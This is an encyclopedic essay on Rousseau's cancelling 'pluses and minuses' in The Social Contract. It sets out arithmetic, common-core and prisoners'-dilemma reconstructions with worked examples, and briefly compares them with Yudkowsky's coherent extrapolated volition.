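# Rousseau's cancelling "pluses and minuses": mathematical reconstructions and the comparison with coherent extrapolated volition

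## Rousseau's passage of 1762

In *The Social Contract* (1762) the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a state is legitimate only if the general will of its citizens governs it. The general will looks to the citizens' common interest, and in Book II, chapter 3, Rousseau put its relation to what people want for themselves as a piece of arithmetic. Take everybody's private wills, he wrote, remove "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", and what remains, "as the sum of the differences", is the general will. (The English is G. D. H. Cole's, from *The Social Contract*.)

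Scholars have not settled what calculation Rousseau was describing. He gave no worked example and did not say what the pluses and minuses measure. John Plamenatz dismissed the analogy in 1963 as "sheer nonsense", and Bonnie Honig in 2007 as "fuzzy maths". *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale* (Dobrescu, 2009) quotes both verdicts and argues that the mathematics is real and recoverable. If the cancelling is a procedure, an assembly of self-interested people could arrive at their common interest by voting and counting. If it is a figure of speech, Rousseau still needs to explain how private interests produce a common one. *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will* (Hatch, 2024) finds "little agreement" even on what the general will is, with some interpreters defining it by a voting procedure and others by a common good that does not depend on the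 vote.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought more and had the character they wish they had, so far as those idealised wishes agree. The AI is to act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". This can be compared with Rousseau's passage because interfering waves can cancel each other, much as his pluses and minuses do.

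### Private will, will of all, general will

A private will (*volonté particulière*, Cole's "particular will") is what a person wants in view of his or her own interest. Rousseau introduces it in Book I, chapter 7, through a man who shares the general will as a citizen but also has a private will as a man. The man thinks the others would lose less if he didn't pay what he owes the common cause than he would lose by paying it. He would like to keep the rights of a citizen without fulfilling the duties of a subject. Rousseau adds that the spread of this injustice would ruin the state.

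The will of all (*volonté de tous*) is just the sum of such private wills, whereas the general will (*volonté générale*) considers only the common interest. Because they differ in aim, one cannot tell them apart by counting heads. In a note to Book II, chapter 2, Rousseau says that a will need not be unanimous to be general, provided that every vote counts. Unanimity also does not prove that a general will exists. As an example of fear turning votes into acclamation, he recalls the Roman senators who, under the emperor Otho, cursed Otho's rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that Vitellius would not know what each of them had said if he ever came to power.

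In Book II, chapter 4, Rousseau also writes that the general will must come from all and apply to all, and that it loses its rightness when it is directed at a particular person or fact. When the people of Athens appointed or punished a leader, they acted as magistrates and had no general will in the strict sense. Any calculation of the general will therefore covers only proposals for laws that bind everyone.

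### The chapter, clause by clause

In chapter 3, *Whether the general will is fallible*, Rousseau says that the general will is always right, but that a people may still decide wrongly because people do not always see their own good, though they always want it. He needs a way to get from what citizens actually want to what is good for all of them, and he offers the cancelling as that way. He says that the will of all and the general will "often" differ a great deal, which allows that they may sometimes coincide.

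Rousseau's *Du contrat social, ou principes du droit politique* then describes the subtraction: *ôtez de ces mêmes volontés les plus et les moins qui s'entre-détruisent*. "These same wills" are the private wills from the previous clause, so Rousseau starts from what people want for themselves and says nothing here about their opinions of the public good. Because there is no comma before *qui*, he most naturally means only the pluses and minuses that cancel, and others may remain, which suggests a net balance. He could also mean that all pluses and minuses cancel, so that whatever remains was never a plus or a minus, which suggests a core that everybody's will contains. Eighteenth-century punctuation is too loose to decide between these readings.

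The verb *s'entre-détruire* means "to destroy one another", which is stronger than "cancel". Rousseau used it again in his *Considérations sur le gouvernement de Pologne* of 1771–72 to describe a state whose members' movements destroy one another, like bodies pushing in opposite directions, so that the whole body stirs a great deal and does nothing. In Book I, chapter 6 of the *Social Contract*, he has the founders of a state unite their strength into a "sum of forces". These passages are some evidence, though hardly proof, that he was thinking of mechanics as much as of bookkeeping. The Polish parallel is limited because the movements there leave no remainder, and the remainder is the whole point of the 1762 sentence.

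Rousseau calls what remains a *somme des différences*, and most of the difficulty in interpreting the passage comes from this phrase. (It is not a later printer's slip, since the Amsterdam edition of 1762, *Du contract social; ou principes du droit politique*, has it too.) A difference may be the result of a subtraction, as 2 is the difference between 5 and 3, or the distance between one person's will and another's. Rousseau does not say which he means. He has also just called the will of all a sum. If it were an ordinary total of positive and negative numbers, cancelling a plus three against a minus three would not change it, and the general will could never differ from the will of all. Rousseau says that it often does. Either the will of all is some other sort of sum, or the "differences" are not simply the figures left after cancelling.

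Rousseau then says the method works if the people are sufficiently informed and the citizens have no communication with one another. In Cole's translation, "the grand total of the small differences" would then always give the general will. The word "total" is Cole's addition, and it is misleading. Rousseau wrote *du grand nombre de petites différences*, "from the great number of small differences". He claims that the general will results when the differences are many and small. This could happen through addition, but it could just as well be an effect of large numbers, in the way that many small errors tend to even out.

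It is unclear how much discussion Rousseau meant to forbid. "No communication" sounds absolute, and in Book IV he counts long debates among the signs that private interests are gaining influence. But in the next sentence he contrasts this condition with intrigues and factions, and Dobrescu takes the ban to cover only the distorted information that faction leaders give their followers. That fits Rousseau's remark, a few lines earlier, that the people are never corrupted but often deceived. On this narrower reading, citizens may talk as long as each forms his own view.

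Factions distort the result in stages. When citizens form a partial association, its will is general for its members and private in relation to the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* treats this corporate will as a separate level between the private and the general will. Rousseau writes that there are then no longer as many votes as men, "but only as many as there are associations". The differences become fewer and the result less general. Finally, when one association outweighs all the others together, a "single difference" replaces the sum of small ones, there is no longer a general will, and the winning opinion is only a private one. Rousseau never explicitly says that the differences grow larger as they become fewer, but he clearly implies it, since they start out "small" and end as one difference large enough to decide the result.

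Rousseau's first remedy is to have no associations at all, as he believed Lycurgus had arranged at Sparta. Failing that, a state should have as many as possible and keep them equal, as Solon, Numa and Servius did. In a second footnote, he quotes Machiavelli's view that divisions harm a republic when they breed sects and parties, and may help it when they do not. Rousseau therefore does not see disagreement itself as a defect, and his method depends on it.

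### The footnote on d'Argenson

Rousseau attached a note to the verb *s'entre-détruisent*, and it is the closest he comes to explaining the cancelling. In it he quotes the Marquis d'Argenson, a former French foreign minister, as saying that every interest has its own principles and that two particular interests come to agree by opposing a third. Rousseau adds that d'Argenson might have said that the agreement of all interests arises by opposition to each person's interest. Without different interests, he writes, people would scarcely feel the common interest, because it would never meet an obstacle, and politics "would cease to be an art".

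In the original remark, from *Considérations sur le gouvernement ancien et présent de la France*, d'Argenson says that two interests agree "par une raison opposée" to the interest of a third. He thought this made general laws hard to compose well, and concluded that they should be as simple as possible. Rousseau's wording is a little shorter, but the difference may not be significant, because the book circulated in manuscript for years before it was printed in 1764, and the bookseller admitted that his own copy was full of mistakes. Rousseau did put the idea to a different use. He held that the opposition of interests, which d'Argenson saw as an obstacle to general laws, brings a common interest to light.

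The first half of the note fits a case where two downstream villages agree to make a third, upstream, pay for repairing the river bank. The second half is odder, because when all agree there is no third party left to oppose, so what they oppose must be something in each of them. Suppose all three villages want a rule against dumping waste in the river, but each would also like an exemption for itself. The rule goes against each village's private wish and still serves all three. The man in Book I who wants a citizen's rights without a subject's duties is in the same position as each village.

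Rousseau's footnote changes the arithmetic by setting each person's private interest against the agreement of everybody, including that person. In an ordinary picture of votes, one person's plus is set against another's minus.

### Evidence from other chapters

Book II, chapter 1, supports the idea of a shared core. Rousseau writes that the clash of private interests made societies necessary and the agreement of those same interests made them possible. What the different interests have in common forms the social tie, and no society could exist if they did not all agree on some point. Finding what several interests have in common is more like finding where circles overlap than like adding, and a large overlap between two circles does not help if a third lies elsewhere. In a passage of Book IV, chapter 1, that Hatch quotes, Rousseau says that a man who pursues an advantage for himself alone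 still wants the public good as strongly as anyone else, apart from that one advantage. This also supports the idea of a shared core, since without that advantage he would want what everyone wants.

In Book II, chapter 4, Rousseau moves from private to common interest without arithmetic. Everyone who votes on a law for "each" citizen thinks of himself as one of them, so he submits to the conditions he imposes on others. The generality of the law filters private interests, because a citizen cannot propose a burden for his neighbours alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only if citizens live in broadly similar circumstances. Otherwise the same law burdens some more heavily than others.

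In Book IV, chapter 2, *Voting*, Rousseau treats votes as judgments, which can be true or false, whereas the wills of Book II, chapter 3, are wants. When someone proposes a law, he says, the people are asked whether it conforms to the general will, and each man's vote states his opinion on that point. In the translation that Hatch uses, "the tally of the votes yields the declaration of the general will". A citizen on the losing side learns that he was mistaken about what the general will was.

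Rousseau adds in the next paragraph that all of this presupposes that the qualities of the general will still reside in the majority. Once they no longer do, there is no freedom whichever side one takes. The general will is therefore not simply whatever the majority decides. Hatch treats this proviso as a serious objection to purely procedural accounts, and it does seem to refute the simplest of them. Rousseau also varies the size of the majority required. The graver the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity, and a margin of one vote should be enough only where a decision is urgent.

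### Five questions for a reconstruction

Dobrescu asks that a reconstruction explain how the cancelling connects with the sum, and why the connection weakens step by step as factions form. Most attempts explain part of this. Together with Rousseau's own conditions, these requirements give five questions for a reconstruction to answer.

1. What are the quantities? Within a single chapter Rousseau speaks of wills, interests, votes and opinions, and he never says which of them carries a plus or a minus sign. They might be strengths of desire, gains and losses, or simply votes for and against.

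2. What cancels? It may be one citizen's support against another's opposition to the same proposal. The footnote suggests instead that each citizen's wish for special treatment gives way before the agreement of all.

3. What is summed? The answer has to make "differences" into things that one can add, and it has to allow the general will and the will of all to come apart for the same people with the same wants.

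4. Why must the differences be many and small? Plain subtraction works as well on two large numbers as on a thousand little ones. If Rousseau meant the condition seriously, the operation must be one in which number and size affect the outcome.

5. Why do factions spoil the result? Adding figures in bundles gives the same total as adding them singly. So either membership changes what people want or how they vote, or the count treats each bundle as a single vote and loses what was inside it.

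## Taking the subtraction literally, 1899 to 1963

If the pluses and minuses are what each citizen would gain or lose from a proposed law, and they cancel arithmetically, Rousseau's instruction can be tried on numbers. For example, an assembly of five people might be considering three proposals: a dyke against the river, a tariff on imported cloth, and a yearly festival. Each person values each proposal in the same unit, such as days' wages a year, after paying their share of the cost.

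| Proposal | Anna | Boris | Clara | David | Emma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyke | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 10 |
| Tariff | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Festival | +2 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Anna and Boris weave cloth and want the tariff. Clara and David sell imported cloth and would lose as much as the weavers would gain. Emma doesn't care either way. The festival pleases three people and mildly annoys two.

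The obvious calculation is netting, which adds the support for each proposal, subtracts the opposition, and keeps the proposal if the total is positive. Netting keeps the dyke (10) and the festival (4) but not the tariff (0). A show of hands would give the same result, with the dyke winning 5–0, the festival winning 3–2, and the tariff tied at 2–2.

On the common-core reading, only what every private will contains survives the cancelling, and here that is only the dyke. The festival drops out because David and Emma don't want it, however much the other three do. The result for each row of the table depends on its lowest entry, whereas under netting it depends on the row's sum.

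The two calculations also need different information. Netting works only if a day's wages gained by Anna offsets a day's wages lost by David. If David and Emma each lost 4 because of the festival's noise, the festival's total would fall to −2 and netting would drop it, although the vote would still be 3–2. The common-core reading needs only the signs, which counts in its favour because Rousseau's citizens vote and nobody measures how much they care.

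### Cancelling leaves the total unchanged

The main difficulty with netting is that cancelling is a way of doing the addition, so it can't alter the result, whatever the units. The festival has 6 pluses and 2 minuses, for a net of 4. Striking out 2 from each side leaves 4 pluses, which is the same net. In general, with *P* pluses and *M* minuses, striking out the same amount *c* from both sides gives (*P* − *c*) − (*M* − *c*) = *P* − *M*.

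If Rousseau meant that pluses and minuses cancel as in ordinary arithmetic, the will of all and the general will are the same number for the dyke, the tariff, the festival and any other proposal, so the cancelling he described changes nothing.

One way to resolve the difficulty is to say that Rousseau used "sum" loosely, to mean a collection. Dobrescu (2007), in *Démocratie arithmétique, démocratie algébrique*, finds that Rousseau uses "will of all" both for the original collection of private wills and for what it becomes after splitting into blocs. In the later article, Dobrescu concedes that the will of all is also, in some way, the mathematical total of those private wills, and treats the link between the two senses as unsolved. If the will of all is the collection, then in the assembly of five it is the fifteen figures in the table, and the general will is the column of three totals.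 This reading makes the two wills always different, but Rousseau's "often" suggests that they sometimes coincide. Other interpreters have tried to resolve the difficulty by treating private wills as vectors, which have a direction as well as a size.

Netting also fits poorly with the phrase "sum of the differences". It yields one difference for each proposal (10 − 0 for the dyke, 6 − 6 for the tariff, 6 − 2 for the festival), but Rousseau wants a sum of many differences. Adding the three results gives 14, and that total doesn't show which proposals to enact.

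### Bosanquet's objection to summing

In 1899 the British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet objected to the idea of reaching a general will by summing private wills. He took Rousseau to believe that if private wills compete freely, their differences will probably cancel and the general will can emerge, as a constant factor shows through many random variations. Bosanquet thought that adding up private aims produces only a sum of private aims, whatever the result. Even a unanimous vote would be only such a sum if each voter had considered just the effect on his own affairs.

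Bosanquet used the example of a library in which every book may carry the owner's name, though the name doesn't show what kind of book any of them is. Similarly, five people may all want a measure for five unconnected reasons and agree on nothing beyond the point they have to settle that day. Bosanquet thought a truly general will belongs to the way people live together and is not just a feature that their separate wishes happen to share.

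Bosanquet gave an example from Athenian history. Themistocles persuaded the assembly to spend the revenue from its silver mines on a fleet instead of dividing it among the citizens, and that fleet later fought the Persians at Salamis. Bosanquet asked what would have followed if Themistocles had lost. Every citizen might have preferred his own share of the silver, so the will of all would have been clear but against the common interest of Athens.

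Suppose someone in the assembly of five proposes to share out the town's savings, at +2 for each person. That row of the table would be identical to the dyke's. Netting and the common-core reading would both keep the proposal, because both use only what each person gains. If an interest that people have in common differs from private interests that happen to line up, the table does not record the difference, so neither reading can detect it.

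Rousseau can reply that he requires the people to be sufficiently informed. An Athenian who knew that the Persians were coming could have preferred the fleet out of self-interest, and adding up the private interests in the same way would then have favoured the fleet. Bosanquet anticipated this reply. He answered that saying the will of all would be right if everyone followed his *true* interest is only saying that it would be right if everyone pursued the common interest. This answer works against someone who defines a true interest as one that agrees with the common good, but less well against someone who only means a private interest corrected for missing facts. The silver-mine case could well be of the second kind.

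Bosanquet proposed instead what he called the real will. To reach it, what a person wants at any moment has to be corrected by what he wants at all other moments, which also requires bringing it into harmony with what others want, corrected in the same way. He thought that after enough correction people might not recognise the result as their own will, though every part of it would follow from wishes they actually have. He found a hint of this idea in Rousseau's chapters on the legislator, the founder who shapes a people's laws and customs. But he thought that by relying on the separate, unassisted opinions of isolated citizens in the arithmetic of II.3, Rousseau had made the will of all sovereign after all.

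Most later interpreters did not adopt his idea of a real will. *Understanding the General Will* (Dagger, 1981) describes a growing agreement that one can explain the general will in "rationalistic terms", without metaphysics or psychology, whereas earlier explanations had referred to "real" and "higher" wills. But interpreters still had to determine whether the arithmetic in Rousseau's text made sense.

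### Plamenatz's algebra

Plamenatz (1963), in *Man and Society*, argued that the general will can't be both what is left once the private parts of people's wills have cancelled and the sum of the differences. Let three people's wills be *x* + *a*, *x* + *b* and *x* + *c*, where *x* is what all three want and *a*, *b* and *c* are what each wants for himself. Cancelling the private parts leaves *x*, but the sum of the differences is *a* + *b* + *c*.

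The second answer gives a bad result for the assembly of five. There *x* is the dyke, which is in everyone's will, and the differences are what people want about the tariff and the festival, which add up to 0 and +4 respectively. The "sum of the differences" would therefore be the festival, and the general will would leave out the dyke, the only proposal that all five people want.

The argument depends on taking a difference to be whatever sets one person's will apart from another's, but a difference can also be the result of a subtraction. Subtracting each person's private part from his own will gives (*x* + *a*) − *a*, (*x* + *b*) − *b* and (*x* + *c*) − *c*. Each equals *x*, so their sum is 3*x*, the common part counted once for each person. On this reading the remainder and the sum of the differences agree, and Plamenatz's contradiction disappears.

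Rousseau wrote that the pluses and minuses destroy *one another*, but here someone removes *a* from the first will, *b* from the second and *c* from the third. That person would have to know beforehand which part of each will was private.

One can restore the literal meaning of "cancel" by supposing that the private parts offset one another, as they do over the tariff, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 0. Adding the three wills then gives 3*x*. But the differences, in Plamenatz's sense, now sum to zero. And 3*x* is the total of the private wills, so the general will again equals the will of all.

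So Plamenatz's algebra shows that plain addition leaves few ways to make sense of the sentence, though not that the sentence is nonsense on every construction. An interpreter can have private wills that cancel one another, a sum of differences that equals the common part, or a general will that differs from the total of private wills, but none of the constructions above gives all three.

The later dismissals are less specific and less useful than Plamenatz's charge, which one can check line by line. The phrase "fuzzy maths" comes from Honig's *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007), which is about paradoxes of democratic legitimacy. Dobrescu notes that this verdict follows the political theorist Seyla Benhabib. In *Desire, Decision and Faculty* (2011), MacLean reports that more than one interpreter has found the general will itself a "confused muddle", and asks whether that verdict is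 too easy.

### The case for a common core

The natural defence of Rousseau is to accept *x* and give up the sum. This fits Book II, chapter 1, where Rousseau says that what different interests have in common forms the social tie, and that society should be governed solely on that basis. He doesn't mention totals there. A defender can say that chapter 3 repeats this thought in terms borrowed from mathematics, and that only the word "sum" has to go. Losing the word matters little, because if every private will leaves the same remainder, adding the remainders just produces more of the same thing.

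The common-core reading also solves the problem with netting. In the assembly of five it removes the festival, which had a total of 4, so the grand total falls from 14 to 10 and the general will no longer equals the will of all. It also explains why Rousseau says the two "often" differ. They coincide when nobody wants anything that the others don't also want, and differ otherwise.

MacLean argues that the general will in Books I and II is best understood as a desire for the common good, which each citizen has alongside his private will. This suggests what *x* might be in a real person. *Three General Wills in Rousseau (2022)* likewise identifies in the *Social Contract* a personal will toward the common good, alongside the declared will of assemblies. But in that article's account, citizens declare their common good through deliberation and "private discernment". If this is right, people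 find the common part by thinking about it, and the arithmetic describes at most the result.

The reading has a serious weakness, though, because it requires unanimity of interest. If Emma lived on a hill that never floods, the dyke would be worth −1 to her instead of +2. Its total would still be 7 and four out of five people would still want it, but the common core would be empty. Yet Rousseau says that a will need not be unanimous to be general. A defender can answer that he was talking about votes, and that people may vote against their own interest by mistake. This is true, but Emma would not be mistaken in opposing the dyke, since she would be paying for something she doesn't need.

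Larger assemblies make this worse. If each citizen independently has a 95 per cent chance of gaining from a proposal, the chance that all of them gain is about 77 per cent with five citizens and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Adding a citizen can remove proposals from the common core but can never add any. The common-core reading therefore makes a large number of citizens a disadvantage, whereas Rousseau says that the general will results from a *great* number of small differences.

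The literal reading accounts better for the word "small". Suppose the dyke is worth 2 to a typical citizen, and private circumstances raise or lower that figure. Everybody still gains, and the dyke stays in the core, as long as no one's circumstances take off as much as 2. Emma's move took off 3. Small differences therefore leave a common interest intact, but large ones can destroy it, which is at least half of what Rousseau says.

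A defender might look for the core in people's aims instead of in particular proposals. Even Emma would presumably like her neighbours' town not to flood. This move is appealing because people can share an aim without seeing what it requires. In MacLean's example, most North Americans in the 1950s were unaware of the dangers of chemicals such as DDT and might have called anyone who warned of them a crackpot, yet most parents did not want their children to die of diseases caused by pollution.

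But shared aims don't determine which laws to pass. A town can protect itself from floods by building a dyke, diverting the river, or moving the lowest houses, and each option burdens different people. A common core made up of proposals would settle what the assembly should enact, but there may well be no proposals that everyone shares. Defining the core as a set of aims usually avoids this problem but leaves the assembly to argue about everything it has to decide. That is a serious problem for Rousseau, who needs a general will that produces laws.

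Neither literal reading explains the harm done by factions, because that harm comes from how the assembly counts votes, not from the size of anyone's plus or minus. If Anna, Boris and Clara form a festival club and promise to vote together, nobody's gains or losses change, so the totals and the common core stay the same. The result changes only if the club counts as a single voter, as Rousseau says happens when there are only as many votes as associations. The festival then loses 2 to 1 instead of winning 3 to 2.

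The table also leaves out the incentive not to pay for the dyke, the one proposal on which both readings agree. Each of the five gains 2 if all of them pay, but any one of them might gain more by not paying if the other four paid and the dyke was still built. Runciman and Sen centred their 1965 reading on this wish to let the others pay.

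## Runciman and Sen's prisoners' dilemma reading, 1965

Rousseau's distinction between the general will and the will of all may make sense even if his arithmetic doesn't. In *Games, Justice and the General Will* (1965), the sociologist W. G. Runciman and the economist Amartya Sen explained the distinction with the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they needed to be. They never quoted the sentence about pluses and minuses.

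Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and few philosophers had yet applied it to morals or politics. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, gives only two mid-century examples, this paper and a 1955 work by R. B. Braithwaite. Runciman and Sen used the prisoners' dilemma, which, according to Dagger, had become a common way of explaining the general will by 1981. In a note to the German translation, *Spiele, Gerechtigkeit und der allgemeine Wille*, Waltraud Schelkle adds that economists know the same problem from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*, also of 1965: many people who each act rationally can prevent a result they all want.

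### Two prisoners

A prosecutor suspects two people of committing a serious crime together but doesn't have enough evidence to try them for it. He questions them separately and offers both the same terms. If both confess, he will ask for six years each instead of the usual ten. If neither does, he can convict them only of illegally possessing weapons, which carries two years. If only one confesses, that person gets one year and the other gets ten.

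| Years in prison (first, second) | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 2, 2 | 10, 1 |
| First confesses | 1, 10 | 6, 6 |

If the second prisoner confesses, the first gets six years by confessing and ten by staying silent. If the second stays silent, the first gets one year by confessing and two by staying silent. Confessing is therefore better for the first prisoner in both cases, and the same is true for the second. If each cares only about his own sentence, both confess and serve six years, although they would have served two if both had stayed silent.

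Meeting beforehand and promising to stay silent doesn't help the prisoners, because each still decides alone whether to confess. Breaking the promise shortens a prisoner's sentence by one year if the other keeps it and by four years if the other breaks it. Runciman and Sen concede that playing the game repeatedly can lead to cooperation under some conditions, but they point out that social situations rarely repeat exactly.

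### The two wills as two outcomes

Runciman and Sen think the essence of Rousseau's distinction is this conflict between what seems better for each person and what would be best for both. When the prisoners pursue their own interests separately, they get six years each, which is the will of all. The general will is for two years each, which they can secure only through an enforced agreement. Each prisoner has a private will to confess and a general will to stay silent.

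Both prisoners should be glad to appoint a third person to make sure that neither confesses, because this spares each of them four years in prison. This gives a fairly plain meaning to Rousseau's notorious claim in Book I, chapter 7, that anyone who refuses to obey the general will must be "forced to be free". Force helps the prisoners get what they want here, although it usually stops people from doing so.

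Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, asks whether enforced cooperation would be justified and whether the people concerned should welcome it. The prisoners should welcome it if the alternative is no enforcement. But each would prefer a guard who silenced only the other prisoner, so that he himself could confess and serve one year. They can agree on enforcement only if it binds both.

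Rousseau imposes this restriction in Book III, chapter 16, where he says that citizens may all prescribe what all should do, but none may demand that another do what he does not do himself. If a rule has to treat both prisoners alike, the only possible outcomes are (2, 2) and (6, 6), so self-interest alone will lead each prisoner to vote for silence. It will also lead him to break the rule if nobody enforces it.

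### The passages behind the reading

Much of the textual evidence that Runciman and Sen collect is also compatible with other readings, such as the common-core reading. This includes Rousseau's statements that the general will tends to the public advantage and to equality, that it comes from all and applies to all, and that the voters' common interest does more than their number to make it general.

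In a more distinctive passage, in Book IV, chapter 1, Rousseau describes a man who detaches his own interest from the common one. The man sees that he can't separate them completely, but "his share in the public mishaps seems to him negligible" beside the exclusive advantage he is after. Runciman and Sen say that this exactly describes a prisoner who breaks his promise. The passage is strong evidence for their reading because the man understands that he is harming a common interest in which he shares, and he still comes out ahead.

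Their use of the legislator is less convincing. In Book II, chapter 7, Rousseau says that individuals find it hard to see the advantages they might get from the continual privations that good laws impose. Runciman and Sen take the legislator to be guiding people who follow their rational self-interest at the expense of their real advantage. But Rousseau's citizens in this chapter need someone to make them understand how good laws benefit them, whereas the prisoners already see that two years are better than six and need someone to enforce their agreement.

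Runciman and Sen could also have used Book II, chapter 6. Rousseau writes there that without sanctions, the laws of justice benefit the wicked and ruin the just, when the just man observes them towards everyone and nobody observes them towards him. The just man is in the position of the prisoner who keeps his promise and serves ten years. Rousseau concludes that people need conventions and laws.

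### The dyke as a five-person game

The standard prisoners' dilemma has two players, while Rousseau's citizens are many and usually have to pay for something. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) notes that game theorists have usually modelled the provision of public goods, such as national defence, as a prisoners' dilemma with many players. The dyke in the assembly of five fits this model.

Suppose each person can contribute work and materials worth 3 days' wages. Each contribution makes the dyke a little stronger, which is worth 1 day's wages to each of the five, including the contributor. If all contribute, each receives 5 and contributes 3, which leaves the gain of 2 that the assembly expected from the dyke. But Anna gets back only 1 from her own contribution of 3, so she loses 2 by making it.

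| Neighbours who contribute | Anna's result if she contributes | Anna's result if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

If *k* neighbours contribute, Anna gets *k* + 1 − 3 by contributing and *k* by not contributing, so contributing always leaves her 2 worse off. The others are in the same position, so if each decides separately, nobody contributes, there is no dyke, and everyone gets 0 instead of 2.

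This game fits the man in Book IV better than the story of the prisoners does. A prisoner who confesses does himself no harm, because confessing shortens his own sentence whatever the other does. If Anna withholds her contribution, the dyke is weaker and she loses 1 along with everyone else, which is her share in the public mishap. The 3 she saves is her exclusive advantage.

The game also shows the mistake made by the man in Book I, who thinks that the others would lose less by his not paying than he would lose by paying. If Anna doesn't pay, she gains 2 and each of her four neighbours loses 1. Her gain is larger than any one neighbour's loss but smaller than their combined loss of 4.

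The game distinguishes the dyke from sharing out the town's savings, which neither netting nor the common-core reading can do. Everyone is happy to take a share of the savings, but the dyke requires each person to do something that isn't in their individual interest, so the two wills diverge over the dyke but not over the savings. This partly answers Bosanquet's objection to summing, because it shows that a common interest can differ from private interests that merely line up, even if it consists only of private gains. It doesn't settle his question of whether the Athenians should have shared out their silver in the first place.

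It also limits the reply that well-informed self-interest would have been enough to save Athens. A citizen who knew that the Persians were coming would have had a selfish reason to *vote* for the fleet. But if the city had handed out the silver and asked for voluntary donations to build ships, he would have had a selfish reason to keep his share.

### Arrow's two orderings

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow had described another way to separate the two wills. As Runciman and Sen quote him, he summed up the idealist doctrine as the view that each individual has two orderings, or rankings from better to worse: one that the person follows in everyday life, and one that would apply under certain ideal conditions and is in some sense truer. Bosanquet's real will and the extrapolated volition in Yudkowsky's proposal are both orderings of this ideal sort.

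Runciman and Sen need only one preference ordering for each person. A prisoner prefers a sentence of one year to two, two to six, and six to ten. He has these same preferences when he confesses and when he wishes somebody would stop both prisoners from confessing. The two wills differ because acting separately and acting under an enforced contract have different results.

In the dyke game, the contract could impose a fine of 3 for not contributing. When *k* neighbours contribute, Anna gets *k* − 3 if she doesn't and *k* − 2 if she does, so contributing is better by 1 whatever *k* is. She still wants to keep as many days' wages as she can. If everyone reasons as she does, all five contribute and nobody pays the fine.

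The alternative is to change Anna's preferences. If she valued each neighbour's gain at a fraction *w* of her own, contributing would be worth −2 + 4*w* to her, and she would contribute without a fine once *w* was more than one half. Anyone justifying the levy this way would have to show that these more generous preferences are really hers. Runciman and Sen do not need to show this, because Anna prefers the levy to having no dyke even if she is completely selfish.

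Rousseau, however, seems to want to change people as well as enforce laws. In Book I, chapter 8, he says that entering civil society produces "a very remarkable change in man", who must now consult his reason before his inclinations. In Book II, chapter 7, he says that whoever founds a people's institutions should feel capable of "changing human nature" and turning each individual into part of a greater whole. In a lecture on Rousseau, the political theorist John T. Scott describes the general will as "at bottom" the will of the citizen and connects it closely with the legislator's science. In *Reflections on Rousseau*, Cohen (1986) also treats the idea that institutions shape people's motives and self-understanding as a central theme in Rousseau.

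Rousseau's description of a healthy state supports the same conclusion. He says in Book IV, chapter 1, that a new law there only puts into words what all the citizens feel, and that each is ready to act on it once he can count on the others. In a prisoners' dilemma, that assurance isn't enough. Even if Anna knows that all four neighbours will contribute, she gets 4 by not contributing and only 2 by contributing.

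Rousseau's peasants seem to be playing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each person prefers to cooperate if enough others do. *Assuring Cooperation* uses stories from Hobbes and Rousseau to distinguish such games from prisoners' dilemmas. The dyke example would become an assurance game if Anna felt ashamed to rely on her neighbours' work and this shame lowered her payoff by 1 for each neighbour who contributed. Her payoff from not contributing would then always be 0, so she would contribute if at least three neighbours did.

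These passages don't refute Runciman and Sen, because Rousseau also thinks citizens need compulsion. If every citizen were like the peasants, nobody would have to be forced to be free. Runciman and Sen's reading best fits people whom good institutions have not yet formed, or a state in decline. But they go too far in attributing to Rousseau the view that each person has a single, settled ordering.

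### Where interests conflict

The philosophers S. I. Benn and R. S. Peters had argued in 1959 that the common good means little more than considering everyone's claims impartially before passing a law. Runciman and Sen think that Rousseau meant more than this, but they accept that the idea loses its meaning when people's real interests conflict. The general will may require Anna to give up an advantage that she could keep only if nobody enforced the agreement, but it can't require her to lose in the long run by her own standards.

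They express this by saying that the general will always meets the Pareto test, which comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off. Moving from 6, 6 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement for the prisoners, but moving to 1, 10 is not, because one of them would serve four more years.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if there is no Pareto improvement on it, which is a much weaker condition. The outcome 1, 10 is Pareto-optimal, since any change would lengthen the shorter sentence, so mutual silence isn't the only Pareto-optimal outcome. What would happen without an agreement matters at least as much as optimality, because both prisoners have to do better than that. Runciman and Sen also deny that Pareto-optimality is enough for social justice.

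In the assembly of five, the dyke passes the test if there is an enforced levy. The tariff fails because Clara and David would lose, and the festival fails because David and Emma would. The common-core reading gives the same results. But Runciman and Sen's reading is more flexible, because it applies to agreements, and people can redesign an agreement until everyone gains from it.

Suppose again that Emma lives on a hill and would lose 1 from the dyke, because each contribution is worth only 0.4 to her. The assembly could exempt all households above the flood line. Emma would then gain 1.6 and the other four would gain 1 each. Rousseau would probably still count this as a law, since he says in Book II, chapter 6, that a law may set up classes of citizens provided it doesn't name the people who belong to them.

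Alternatively, all five could contribute and the other four could pay Emma 0.3 each in compensation. She would gain 0.2 and they would each gain 1.7. Everyone prefers either arrangement to having no dyke, but Emma prefers the exemption and her neighbours prefer the compensation, so the Pareto test doesn't rank one above the other. Runciman and Sen admit that, as a result, the general will yields only a weak ordering, as when drivers all want a rule of the road but disagree about which side to drive on.

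In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, as with the tariff, the general will requires nothing. According to Runciman and Sen, nobody can be forced to be free in such a game unless accepting a loss now serves his long-term interest. They add that the general will may still prescribe fair rules for settling these conflicts if all the players do better in the long run with the rules than without them.

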